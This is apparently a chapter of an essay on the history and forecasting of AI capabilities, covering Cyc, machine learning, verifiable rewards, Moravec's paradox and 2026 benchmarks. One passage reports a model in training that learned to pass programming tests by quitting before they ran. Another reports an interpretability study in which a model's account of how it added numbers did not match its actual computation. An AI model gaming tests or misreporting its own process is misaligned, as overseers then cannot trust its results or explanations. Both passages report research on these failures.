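Lenat's forecast of how much work Cyc would take was surprisingly good, and he was wrong mainly about what that work would achieve. In 1986 he estimated that it would take at least 1,000 person-years, and probably 2,000, which matches the later total. But he expected to need at least 250,000 rules, and his team eventually wrote more than a hundred times as many.

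Cyc is stronger evidence against hand-written rules than a brief academic project would be. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who favours combining symbolic AI with neural networks, wrote in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023* that Lenat was the first to "try really hard to make it actually work". Nobody can rule out that 20,000 person-years would have been enough, but the restaurant example gives a reason to doubt it, because new rules kept creating a need for further rules about when to use them.

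### Another way to build a machine

In all these failures, people wrote the knowledge themselves. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe a rival school of early AI that tried to simulate interacting neurons and relied on learning and statistics, rather than on problem solving and logic as Newell and Simon did. The collapse of expert systems and the disappointment of Cyc are not evidence against the rival school's approach.

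Claude Shannon suggested in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, easily described function. Dreyfus quoted him with approval, but concluded that progress on everyday activities would require machines other than digital computers. Researchers later built learning systems with roughly the property Shannon described, and ran them on ordinary digital computers.

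Lenat made a different mistake about the same technology. He wrote in 1995 that he had taken on Cyc reluctantly, because he was convinced that machine learning and language understanding "would probably never scale up" without a large store of common sense. Later systems learned from examples of text to handle sentences like the ones about the pen and the box, without anybody first writing down a million axioms.

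## What changed when machines learned from examples?

A programmer who cannot define a chair can still point to one, and machine learning needs little more than that. The program is usually a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the first answers are worthless. Training then goes like this:

1. People collect examples and label each one with the right answer, such as "chair" or "not a chair".
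2. The program takes one example and calculates a guess.
3. It compares the guess with the label to get an error.
4. It changes each weight a little, in whichever direction would have made the error smaller.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with other examples, often millions of times.

Researchers then test the program on new examples, because it could do well on the training examples by memorising them.

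### One correction, worked through

Suppose a program judges whether an object is a chair from two inputs. The first is 1 if the object has a back and 0 if it doesn't. The second is the height of its flat surface in metres. The program multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. The total should be 1 for a chair and 0 for anything else. The weights happen to start at 0.2 for the back and 0.4 for the height.

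The first example is a chair with a back and a seat 0.5 metres high:

guess = 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4

The label is 1, so the error is 0.6. To correct a weight, the program adds the error times that weight's input times a small constant, here 0.5, which keeps it from overreacting to a single example:

new weight for the back = 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.5

new weight for the height = 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.55

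With the new weights, the guess for the same chair is 0.775, much closer to 1. If the next example is a table without a back, 0.75 metres high, the guess is about 0.41 when it should be 0. The same procedure then lowers the weight for the height to about 0.40 and does not change the weight for the back, because that input was 0.

The program learned that backs matter more than height without being told, but a person chose those two inputs, and no pair of weights on them will work for a beanbag chair. With a modern image network, nobody has to choose such features, because the input is the colour of every pixel. The network passes these numbers through many layers of weights, and a method called backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. After the weights have been corrected enough times, the early layers usually respond to edges and the later ones to things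 like wheels and faces, although no programmer specified either.

Polanyi's witness, who could recognise a face but not describe it, could train a learning system by labelling photographs. Learning from examples also offers a way to avoid Dreyfus's regress, in which every rule about relevance needed another rule. Training can make an input count for more by giving it a large weight, without a rule stating why it matters.

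For text, people don't even have to write the labels. A language model is trained to predict the next word in a passage from the words before it, and the word that actually follows is the label. Every published sentence can therefore serve as a set of labelled examples.

### Pictures

The best-known evidence that learning from examples works comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li's research group assembled and paid people online to label. From 2010 the group ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could offer five labels for each test image and made an error if none was correct.

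The winning program had an error rate of 28 percent in 2010 and 26 percent in 2011. Both years' winners already learned from examples, but they relied on visual features that researchers had designed by hand. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network that learned its own features. Its error rate was 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the runner-up. The winning error rate fell to about 7 percent in 2014 and under 4 percent in 2015.

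For comparison, the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set. His error rate was 5.1 percent. Many of the categories are breeds of dog, so his score depended more on patient study than on eyesight. A second person, who labelled fewer images, got 12 percent wrong.

The contest also made the programs look more dependable than they were. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing programs' first guesses were correct 11 to 14 percentage points less often on the new photographs than on the original ones.

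Krizhevsky's network used ideas from the 1980s. Researchers had mainly lacked enough labelled pictures and fast enough chips. He trained the network in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Forecasting the date of the breakthrough would therefore have meant predicting the growth of the internet and the market for games as well as progress in AI. A sceptic who said in 1995 that neural networks could not recognise everyday objects would have been right until 2012, when this suddenly changed.

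### Translation

Machine translation changed in two stages. In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM began to replace hand-written grammar rules with statistics from texts that already existed in two languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament. By 2016 Google's translation service used a later form of this method, which looked up likely translations of short phrases and combined them. Its translations were often useful, though they were also often clumsy.

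In 2016, Google replaced its older translation system with a neural network that processed the whole sentence before translating it. Yonghui Wu and colleagues had bilingual people score translations of 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites on a scale from 0 to 6. From Chinese to English, the old system scored 3.69, the new one 4.26 and human translators 4.64. The new system had closed about 60 percent of the gap between the old system and human translators, and 87 percent from English to Spanish.

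The raters saw each sentence on its own, so they could not catch a mistranslated pronoun that referred to something in the previous paragraph. Even so, a single change of method gave Google better results than most people expected from translation software at the time, without linguists having to write more rules about word order.

### Pronouns

A harder test came from a sentence that Terry Winograd, an early researcher on language understanding, wrote in the 1970s: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen, but when "feared" is changed to "advocated", readers take it to mean the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so a reader seems to need some knowledge of councils and protests to tell who is meant.

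In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a set of such pairs, the Winograd Schema Challenge, as a test of machine intelligence. He wanted questions that people find trivial but that a program could not answer by searching the web for words that often occur together. In one pair, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big in one version and too small in the other, and the program must decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase.

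A 2016 contest offered $25,000 to any program that got 90 percent of the puzzles right. The best entry got 58 percent, while guessing would have given about 45. Three years later, OpenAI's language model GPT-2 scored 71 percent on the standard collection without any training on such puzzles. Later that year, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had online workers write about 44,000 similar puzzles, trained a language model on them and reached 90 percent. Scores had gone from poor to good in the last three of the challenge's eight years.

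The meaning of the result is less clear. When Sakaguchi's group removed the puzzles that a program could answer from superficial word associations, the best model got 79 percent of the rest right, compared with 94 percent for people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, a later review co-written by some of the challenge's organisers, accepted that programs had beaten the test but doubted that they had the kind of common sense Levesque had hoped for. Later models also did well on the harder puzzles, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent in 2023.

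By 2026, a single general-purpose model can name the objects in a photograph, translate a page about them and work out what the pronouns refer to. Its weaknesses are mostly in areas where examples are scarce, such as languages with little published text. Performance on all three tasks stayed poor for a long time and then improved within a few years, which makes progress hard to forecast by extending the recent trend.

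### Autor changes his mind

Economists had built a theory of automation on the assumption that computers need explicit rules. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the labour economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the problem that people cannot state the rules for many of the tasks they perform, so programmers cannot automate those tasks. He used it to explain why computers had replaced bookkeepers and clerks, whose work followed set procedures, but not managers, who exercise judgement, or cleaners, who deal with untidy rooms.

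Autor saw two ways around the paradox. Engineers could simplify the surroundings, for example by laying out a warehouse to suit robots, or they could use machine learning. He was not very impressed by machine learning, which he found sometimes accurate and sometimes mediocre. He thought it might fail to recognize some chairs, for example, because an object is a chair if it is suitable for sitting on, and you may not be able to tell that from its shape. He thought replacing people in work that requires adaptability and common sense remained an immense challenge.

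Eight years later, Autor (2022) returned to the chair example and reached the opposite conclusion. A program trained on enough labelled images can now classify chairs accurately, he wrote, so AI "overturns" the assumption that computers can do only what people understand explicitly. He found it harder to say what AI could not do than what it could. But "computers now know more than they can tell us," he wrote. The program cannot state its rules either, so the paradox survived in a new form.

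Autor's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) describes AI as the reverse of older computing, very good at acquiring tacit knowledge but unreliable with facts and numbers. The second half of that description is outdated now that AI helps prove famous theorems. Autor and Thompson write in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that before AI, the main tools that could learn tacitly from experience were work animals.

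Autor has also become less sure how this will affect workers. In 2022 he did not foresee a time when human labour would stop being scarce. In the 2026 essay, he and Thompson ask governments to prepare for two scenarios, including one in which machines strip human expertise of its economic value. They do not say that this scenario is the more likely one.

Daniel Susskind had already objected to the original argument in 2017. He argued that other economists had wrongly assumed a machine must do a task the way a person does, and that people's inability to explain how they do a task had therefore never been the real limit. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, examines how automation affects tacit skill in people. In his model, companies gain at first from automating entry-level work, but young workers miss the practice that would have made them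 experts, and growth may suffer later.

The 2014 argument still circulates. MIT SHASS's *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (2026) describes a Forbes piece that cites Autor's research and Polanyi's paradox to explain why AI cannot mimic an executive's intuition. But an executive's inability to explain her decisions is no longer a good reason to trust her over a machine, though there may be other good reasons. If her company has records of thousands of similar decisions and their results, a program might learn from them. However, the company probably has records of only a few dozen, and some of the results took years to appear.

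### A model that misdescribes its own arithmetic

Autor's remark that computers cannot tell us what they know was about systems that had no way to explain themselves. Language models produce explanations when asked, but these can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study published by Anthropic researchers in March 2025, traced some of the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models.

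In one example, the researchers looked at how the model added 36 and 59. Children learn at school to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens. The researchers found that the model instead used two routes at the same time. One estimated that the answer was in the low nineties. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer must end in 5. The only number near the estimate that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

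When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method, including the carried 1. According to the researchers, it had learned to add and to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many human explanations of addition, which it learned to imitate. But it had to find its own way of getting the answer, because it was predicting the result without writing out any steps.

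This closely resembles the way people explain their own choices, as Nisbett and Wilson describe it. The resemblance shows that a system can learn a skill from examples and still explain that skill falsely, even when it explains fluently, though the causes may differ between people and machines.

The researchers worked with a simplified copy of the model's internal calculations, and they reported that their method gave a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They checked their account by altering parts of the calculation and seeing whether the output changed as expected. They also found the model using the same last-digit calculation in other texts, for example when it had to work out the year of a journal from its volume number. The finding is therefore good evidence about how this model did short sums, but little evidence about a model that writes out its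 working and then uses what it has written.

Researchers can change a single connection in a neural network, see whether it can still perform a skill, and repeat the test as often as they like. Nobody can do this to a cyclist's brain in the middle of a turn, so a machine's unstated skills may turn out to be easier to write down than a person's.

### Learning what somebody could have said

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, had the opposite worry to Autor's, which he called "Polanyi's revenge" in an essay in Communications of the ACM. He accepted that learning from examples was right for recognising faces and voices, because nobody has a conscious theory of how to do it. But he complained that researchers had begun to use it for everything, including tasks whose rules people already know.

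For example, he cited a system that learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples, although the puzzle's rules are simple. He had also heard of companies that turned their written procedures into training data so that a program could learn the procedures from it. He compared this to a new employee who refuses to read the company's instructions and tries to work them out by watching her colleagues.

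Kambhampati thought this was dangerous as well as wasteful. A program that develops its own way of representing a problem may be impossible for people to question or correct. He mentioned a commercially approved system for detecting skin cancer that could be misled by surgical ink marks next to harmless moles. A doctor could have told a trainee in a few seconds to ignore the ink, but had no way to tell the program.

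His complaint about advice is much weaker now than when he wrote the essay. People often give language models written instructions, and the models usually follow them. A model can also write an ordinary program to do a long calculation, which combines learned skill with explicit rules. Few people on either side of the old argument had predicted that learning would produce systems that accept advice. But a model follows instructions using learned weights, so it may misapply a rule that a conventional program would apply every time, and its explanation of the mistake may be wrong.

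### From "can you specify it?" to "can you check it?"

If people no longer need to state the rules for a task, a forecaster can check whether enough examples exist for machines to learn it soon. Kambhampati points out that machine perception improved quickly only after the internet had made labelled pictures, voices and text plentiful. However, a system that learns from examples of human work has no obvious way to become much better than the people it imitates.

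Practice can take it further. Karpathy, who had tested himself against ImageNet, went on to work at OpenAI and lead Tesla's computer-vision team. In 2025 Karpathy, in *Verifiability*, argued that anybody forecasting the effect of computers on jobs in the 1980s should have asked whether a task could be specified. For AI, he thinks the most useful question is whether the result can be verified. A system can practise a task if the environment has three properties:

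- It is resettable, so that the system can start again after a failure.
- It is efficient, so that the system can make a great many attempts.
- It is rewardable, which means that some automatic process can score each attempt.

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a model might attempt the same mathematics problem ten times. If a checker finds two of the answers correct, the training program adjusts the weights to make the steps in those two attempts more likely and the steps in the other eight less likely. Nobody has to show the model a good solution, or know one. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy's view that this method became the major new stage of training that year.

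In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained a language model on problems with checkable answers, without giving it worked solutions. The model's score on a difficult American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 percent to 71 percent. During training, it began to write longer solutions and to go back and correct its own mistakes.

Games had shown the same thing earlier. Strong Go players often cannot say why a move feels right, and Dreyfus had expected computers to have only limited success at the game. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, given only the rules. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The program did not need anyone to explain good play because the rules determine who has won.

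Examples and checks are separate advantages, and a task may have either one without the other:

| Task | Are there many recorded examples? | Can a machine check the result cheaply? |
|---|---|---|
| Translating news from French | yes | only roughly, by comparison with a human translation |
| Proving a theorem | yes, though fewer | yes, if the proof is in a language that a proof checker can read |
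| Fixing a fault in a program | yes | largely, by running tests |
| Writing a good joke | yes | no, people have to judge it |
| Seasoning a soup | recipes, but hardly any records of the taste | no, somebody has to taste it |

Mathematics and programming meet both conditions well. A proof checker such as Lean can reject a faulty proof within seconds or minutes, and it can check thousands of attempts without a break. Models were already advancing fastest in these two fields when Karpathy published his essay, so he was partly explaining a pattern he could see. But his account would also lead one to expect results like the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a year later.

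Models can learn a task well even when success can't be verified exactly. They learned to translate, for example, mainly by imitation. Karpathy allows for this, but he expects progress on tasks without a check to be slower and to depend on imitation or on skills carrying over from other tasks. How much carries over is the biggest uncertainty in his account. If practice in mathematics also makes a model better at planning a business, the gap between checkable and uncheckable tasks could close quickly. If it doesn't, the gap could last a long time.

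A check also brings back part of the old difficulty. People no longer have to formalise the skill, but they still have to formalise what counts as success, and it is easy to leave something out. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported that a model in training had learned to pass programming tests by making the program quit before the tests could run. The tests were meant to show that a program worked, but a program could pass them without working. The more a task resembles McCarthy's rowing boat, with endless ways for an apparent success to be a failure, the harder it is to write a check that a system cannot pass by accident or by exploiting a gap.

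For taste, the check is a person's opinion. Companies train models on people's ratings and have other models grade answers against written checklists, but raters are slow, disagree with each other, and sometimes reward an answer for sounding confident. Touch has the additional problem that the materials have to be reset between attempts. A program can attempt a proof a million times overnight for the price of the electricity, but a robot that practises cracking eggs needs a new egg each time and someone to clean up. At one egg every ten seconds, a million attempts would take almost four months.

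## Are tasks that are easy for people still hard for machines?

Machines were bad at physical skills long before they learned by practising, so the problem is not only that a robot practises cracking eggs far more slowly than a program practises proofs. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

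Moravec gave an evolutionary explanation. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer offspring. He thought the sensory and motor parts of the human brain therefore contain "a billion years of experience" of the world, most of it unconscious. He called abstract thought a "new trick", perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and thought it seemed difficult only because people had not mastered it. If he was right, an engineer who tries to copy an effortless skill has to match a design that natural selection has refined over all that time, while a skill that takes people great effort may be much simpler to build.

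In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker summed up the lesson of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". This implies that forecasters can use human effort to predict how hard a task is for a machine, as long as they reverse it. Explaining failed forecasts such as Papert's summer schedule for computer vision requires only the weaker claim that human effort doesn't predict how hard a task is for a machine.

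### Erdil's version

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) tried to use the paradox to forecast which jobs machines would take over first. He thought a skill's evolutionary age could not fully explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is very old, for example, but computers exchange information far faster than people do.

Erdil began by estimating how much computing the brain does. It has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If each firing counts as one simple arithmetic step, then:

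10¹⁴ synapses × 1 to 100 firings per second = 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ steps per second

The human brain's estimated computing power is roughly that of one H100, a chip that companies use to train and run AI. A person lives for about a billion (10⁹) seconds by age 30, so her brain has performed 10²³ to 10²⁵ steps of computation in that time. Erdil judged that the leading AI systems of 2024 had already used at least as much computation, and far more data.

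Erdil then asked how much of the brain's knowledge could be inherited. Storing one byte for each synapse would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which hold at most 750 megabytes at two bits each. (Erdil gives 400 megabytes, but the argument works with either number.) The brain therefore has room for more than 100,000 times as much information as the genome. Genes cannot encode the strength of every connection. They can only specify things like the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, so people must learn the rest during their lives.

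On this account, evolution gave people a very good way of learning to see and move, rather than storing Moravec's "billion years of experience" in their genes the way a trained network stores what it has learned in its weights. Each child still has to do the learning. The argument does not rule out inherited skills, such as a foal's ability to walk within hours of being born, because a short set of instructions can build something complicated.

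If AI systems have as much computation as the brain and more data, but people still do some tasks better, Erdil infers that the brain must use better algorithms for those tasks. He expects this only when a skill meets two conditions:

1. It is old, so natural selection has had time to improve it.
2. Doing it better made a large difference to survival and reproduction.

Seeing and moving meet both conditions. Communication meets only the first, since an animal gains little from communicating very well when the others do it badly. The kind of reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent to meet the first condition. Erdil also assumes that there were better designs for evolution to find, and he admits the evidence for this is not decisive.

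Erdil proposed that forecasters could recognise the skills evolution has optimised by how little people differ in them, because strong selection leaves people nearly equal. Nobody has genes that make their metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. People tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed everyone else, so walking looks easy and chess looks hard. But Erdil argues that the wider the gap between the median person and the best performers, the sooner we should expect machines to do the task.

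The sign is difficult to use because it requires comparing people with the same amount of training. Professional footballers are far better than the median person, but they have also practised for thousands of hours. Nobody has given a random group of adults the same practice to see how much of the gap would remain. Erdil says the sign doesn't always work well and treats it as one signal among many.

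### How has his forecast done?

Erdil predicted an order and gave no dates.

| Erdil's forecast in December 2024 | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Early: abstract reasoning in mathematics and research | Right about mathematics, less clear for other research |
| Early: software engineering | Right about the order, since programming is one of the fields where models have advanced fastest |
| Early: novels, music and digital art | Hard to score, because he set no standard of quality |
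| Early: parts of senior management that people can do remotely | Too soon to say |
| Late: work that needs dexterity, such as that of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons | Right so far |

Erdil's sign works best in mathematics. Besides the Riemann hypothesis, AI has settled the cycle double cover conjecture, as OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions. The conjecture is about networks of points joined by links. It says that if you can remove any one link without cutting off part of the network, you can choose a collection of loops so that every link lies on exactly two of them. In a triangle, for example, you can choose the same loop twice. Mathematicians had been trying to prove this for general networks since the 1970s. Few people could make any progress on such a problem, so it fits Erdil's sign very well.

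However, AI was already getting better at mathematics when he wrote. It had reached a silver-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad earlier in 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold in 2025. Karpathy's emphasis on checkable results also suggested that AI would progress in mathematics.

The two accounts make different predictions only about skills that are old but easy to check, or new but hard to check. Walking is an old skill, and four-legged robots have learned to do it over rough ground by practising in simulators, where a computer can score millions of attempts. This counts in favour of checkability. Managing a company is new and very hard to check, so machines should learn it early if Erdil is right and later if Karpathy is right. It is a better test than mathematics, but there is no clear result yet.

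### Narayanan's objection

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks that the paradox is neither true nor useful. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) at Harvard publicised his argument in January 2026. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that nobody has ever tested it. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot the results. There are four possible combinations, and he gives examples of them all:

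| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | measuring how bright a picture is, tic-tac-toe | football |
| **Hard for people** | searching the web | spotting hit songs, predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, because a programmer just solves them and moves on. They also avoid tasks that are hard for both, because they don't know how to make progress. Many NP-complete problems belong in this second group. Nobody knows a method that solves every case of such a problem exactly and stays fast as the problem grows, and most experts think there isn't one.

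Leaving out those two boxes can create a pattern where none exists. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each box. Half of the tasks that are easy for people are also easy for machines, so knowing that a task is easy for people doesn't help you predict whether it is easy for machines. But if researchers discuss only the 200 tasks in the same boxes as football and web search, every example they mention will fit the paradox.

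This is a strong objection to Pinker's slogan, but it doesn't show that the early forecasters were right. If there are many tasks in all four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, human effort is still a bad guide to how hard a task is for a machine. Erdil says that the two kinds of difficulty are at best weakly correlated, and explicitly rejects the view that they are unrelated. It is also unclear what a fair sample of tasks would be, because nobody has a list of all tasks, and a forecaster who cares about jobs would want to give plumbing more weight than measuring the brightness of pictures.

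Narayanan also disputes the claim that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s planner that worked out how to stack blocks. According to Narayanan, such programs reason well only in closed domains like chess, where somebody has specified all the rules. Reasoning about law or scientific research also takes common sense, which believers in the paradox say is hard for machines, so they cannot also say that reasoning in general is easy. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning depends on the much older abilities Moravec described, rather than being a separate skill.

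He also suggests two possible non-biological limits on machine reasoning. Nobody can mark millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately, so a program cannot practise legal argument the way it practises chess. And a program that reasons about medicine can use only existing medical knowledge.

### Has open-ended reasoning stayed hard?

Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that reasoning able to replace human experts in open-ended domains was "still very much unsolved". The proofs published since then partly support him, since machines can check proofs. But research mathematics is more open-ended than chess, because proving a conjecture may require inventing ideas rather than choosing from a short list of legal moves. Narayanan also says that much of his writing rests on the idea that superhuman AI reasoning is a myth, but that idea is now very hard to defend for mathematics.

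Office work is a better test of his claim. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes a test in which 18 models each worked through simulated nine-hour days. Their responsibilities changed, and they had to follow the organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6 percent of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4 percent, while 13 of the other models stayed below 20 percent. An employee who failed on three days out of ten would soon lose her job, so Narayanan is still right that models cannot simply replace people at such work. But the best model succeeded more than three times as often as most of the others, so anyone who judged from a typical model would have badly underestimated what the best one could do.

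Stanford HAI reports that AI models score 60 to 90 percent on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. Answering test questions is a much narrower task than advising a client, so these scores don't show whether AI can do the latter.

### Puzzles that people can solve without instructions

The ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet began, are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. The first two versions show coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, which the solver has to work out and apply to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what the aim is.

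People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. In September, six months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

That score depends on how the model took the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two arrangements. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and its best score was 62.7 percent. In the other, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and it scored 99.9 percent. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that settled the cycle double cover conjecture. Sol did badly on the games until engineers let it retain its reasoning and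 shorten long conversations, which tripled its score. Some of the gap between people and machines was therefore due to memory, and was little evidence of whether the model could work out a game.

The organisers had expected people to keep one advantage, which was needing fewer moves to learn a new game. They tested about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and counted the moves of everyone who finished each level. With its reasoning kept, Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of the levels.

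Astra often solved the games by writing down their rules. Its notes described the objects, controls and plans in an algebra-like shorthand it had made up. Programmers had struggled for decades to state the rules of everyday situations. Astra, which had learned from examples, wrote rules for games that were new to it. ARC Prize warns that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed mechanics and definite goals, and it does not regard the result as proof of AGI.

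Most models still fail ARC-AGI-3. On the ARC Prize leaderboard, several models released in October and November 2026 scored below 6 percent, in the same weeks that the best models scored 97 to 100 percent. Progress on the older grid puzzles has spread more widely. In a contest for open-source programs, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

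### Reading a clock and understanding a glance

Clock reading became a favourite example of a simple thing that AI could not do. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, 2026) describes ClockBench, a test launched in September 2025 with 180 clock faces. Five people read 89.1 percent of them correctly, while the best of 11 models read 13.3 percent. When people were wrong, they were typically off by three minutes, compared with an hour for the best model. A year later, the top model score was 66.7 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for people.

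Evolution does not explain this gap well. Clocks with hands are only a few centuries old, and children have to learn to read them, so on Erdil's account the skill should have been among the easier ones for machines. Reading a clock does depend on perceiving where the hands point, but the examples that models learn from may matter more.

Advertisers nearly always photograph watches set to 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image-generating models for pictures of three clocks without naming a time, and in 67 percent of the pictures all three clocks showed 10:10. When the request gave a different time for each clock in digits, the 20 newest models got all three right in only 34 percent of the pictures. This rose to 75 percent when the request described the hands and included a drawing of the correct dial. The result shows how a model can train on a vast number of clock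 images and still learn little about most of the times a clock can show, although the test was of drawing clocks rather than reading them.

People keep a much larger lead in understanding everyday scenes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) includes 522 questions about pictures and short videos, such as whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, or why somebody had stopped running after a bus. The questions were meant to test judgements that people make quickly from everyday experience, even when they find it hard to say how. Twenty people got 93.1 percent right. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, got 53.6 percent.

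People were unsure of their answers to 63 of the questions but still got 85.7 percent of those right, so they often knew the answer without being confident in it. The models had the most trouble with questions about what people in a scene wanted or believed, or how they related to each other. When Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, 53 percent came from misperceiving something visible and 41 percent from failing to infer something the picture did not show. Only 5 percent came from faulty logic, which is close to what Moravec would have expected.

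The test is open to Narayanan's objection, though. Guo and colleagues started with 3,466 questions and kept only those on which reviewers agreed unanimously, so they chose questions that are easy for people. Their result shows that some tasks that are easy for people are still hard for machines, but it doesn't show how common such tasks are.

### Robots

Narayanan warned in January that people were taking false comfort from the idea that robotics is hard. By autumn, test results seemed to support that warning. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines several robot tests and measures the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. That share rose from 17 to 25 percent in the year to August 2026, and then to 43 percent in the next three months. Tasks that need precision showed no measurable progress for a year, then improved suddenly.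 Playground's business is evaluating robots, so it benefits if the subject seems exciting, but it also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

In one ranking of systems that control robots, the top two are language models, ahead of every program designed specifically for the job. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected GPT-6 Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Its fifth attempt was very good. Few people who believed in Moravec's paradox would have expected a program trained largely on text to learn to paint.

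The results vary a lot with the task:

- In a simulated house and factory, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave each model five practice runs at each of ten tasks. The model could keep only the notes and code that it had written, and then faced ten new scenes per task. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 runs.
- On real two-armed robots, GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2 percent of attempts at 16 tasks, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). It was the first model in this test to tie a knot or unfold a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed at the T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts.
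- Google DeepMind announced in November 2026 that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success, in a proof of concept.

The success rate for packing car parts is the most impressive figure, but it comes from the setting least like a home, because similar objects appear in similar places all day on a production line. If the figure means one failure in 25 parts, a robot that packed a part every minute would still need help two or three times an hour.

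### Is the problem data, hardware or the task itself?

A task can stay hard for machines because there are too few examples of it, because the equipment is not good enough, or because the task would be difficult to learn even with plenty of examples and perfect equipment. Moravec and Erdil are mainly talking about the third reason. The robot results reflect all three, so a low score alone does not confirm their theory.

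If a lack of data is the problem, progress should be quick once somebody supplies it. Data for clock reading is easy to supply. Illingworth points out that every clock face has a right answer and that anybody can generate as many labelled examples as they like. Data for robots is much harder to get, because the internet contains billions of sentences but no comparable record of how hard a hand presses on an egg.

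Letting a person control a robot can show whether its body is the problem. If the person can do the task using the same cameras and grippers, the body is good enough and the problem is the software. Tau Robotics' humanoids, which people operate remotely to clean homes, come close to such a test. Their bodies are evidently adequate for at least some housework, even though software cannot yet do the job alone.

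In other cases, the equipment may well cause the failure. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. Fitting the piece requires fine control of force, and without knowing how well a person would do with the same robot arm, we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the model.

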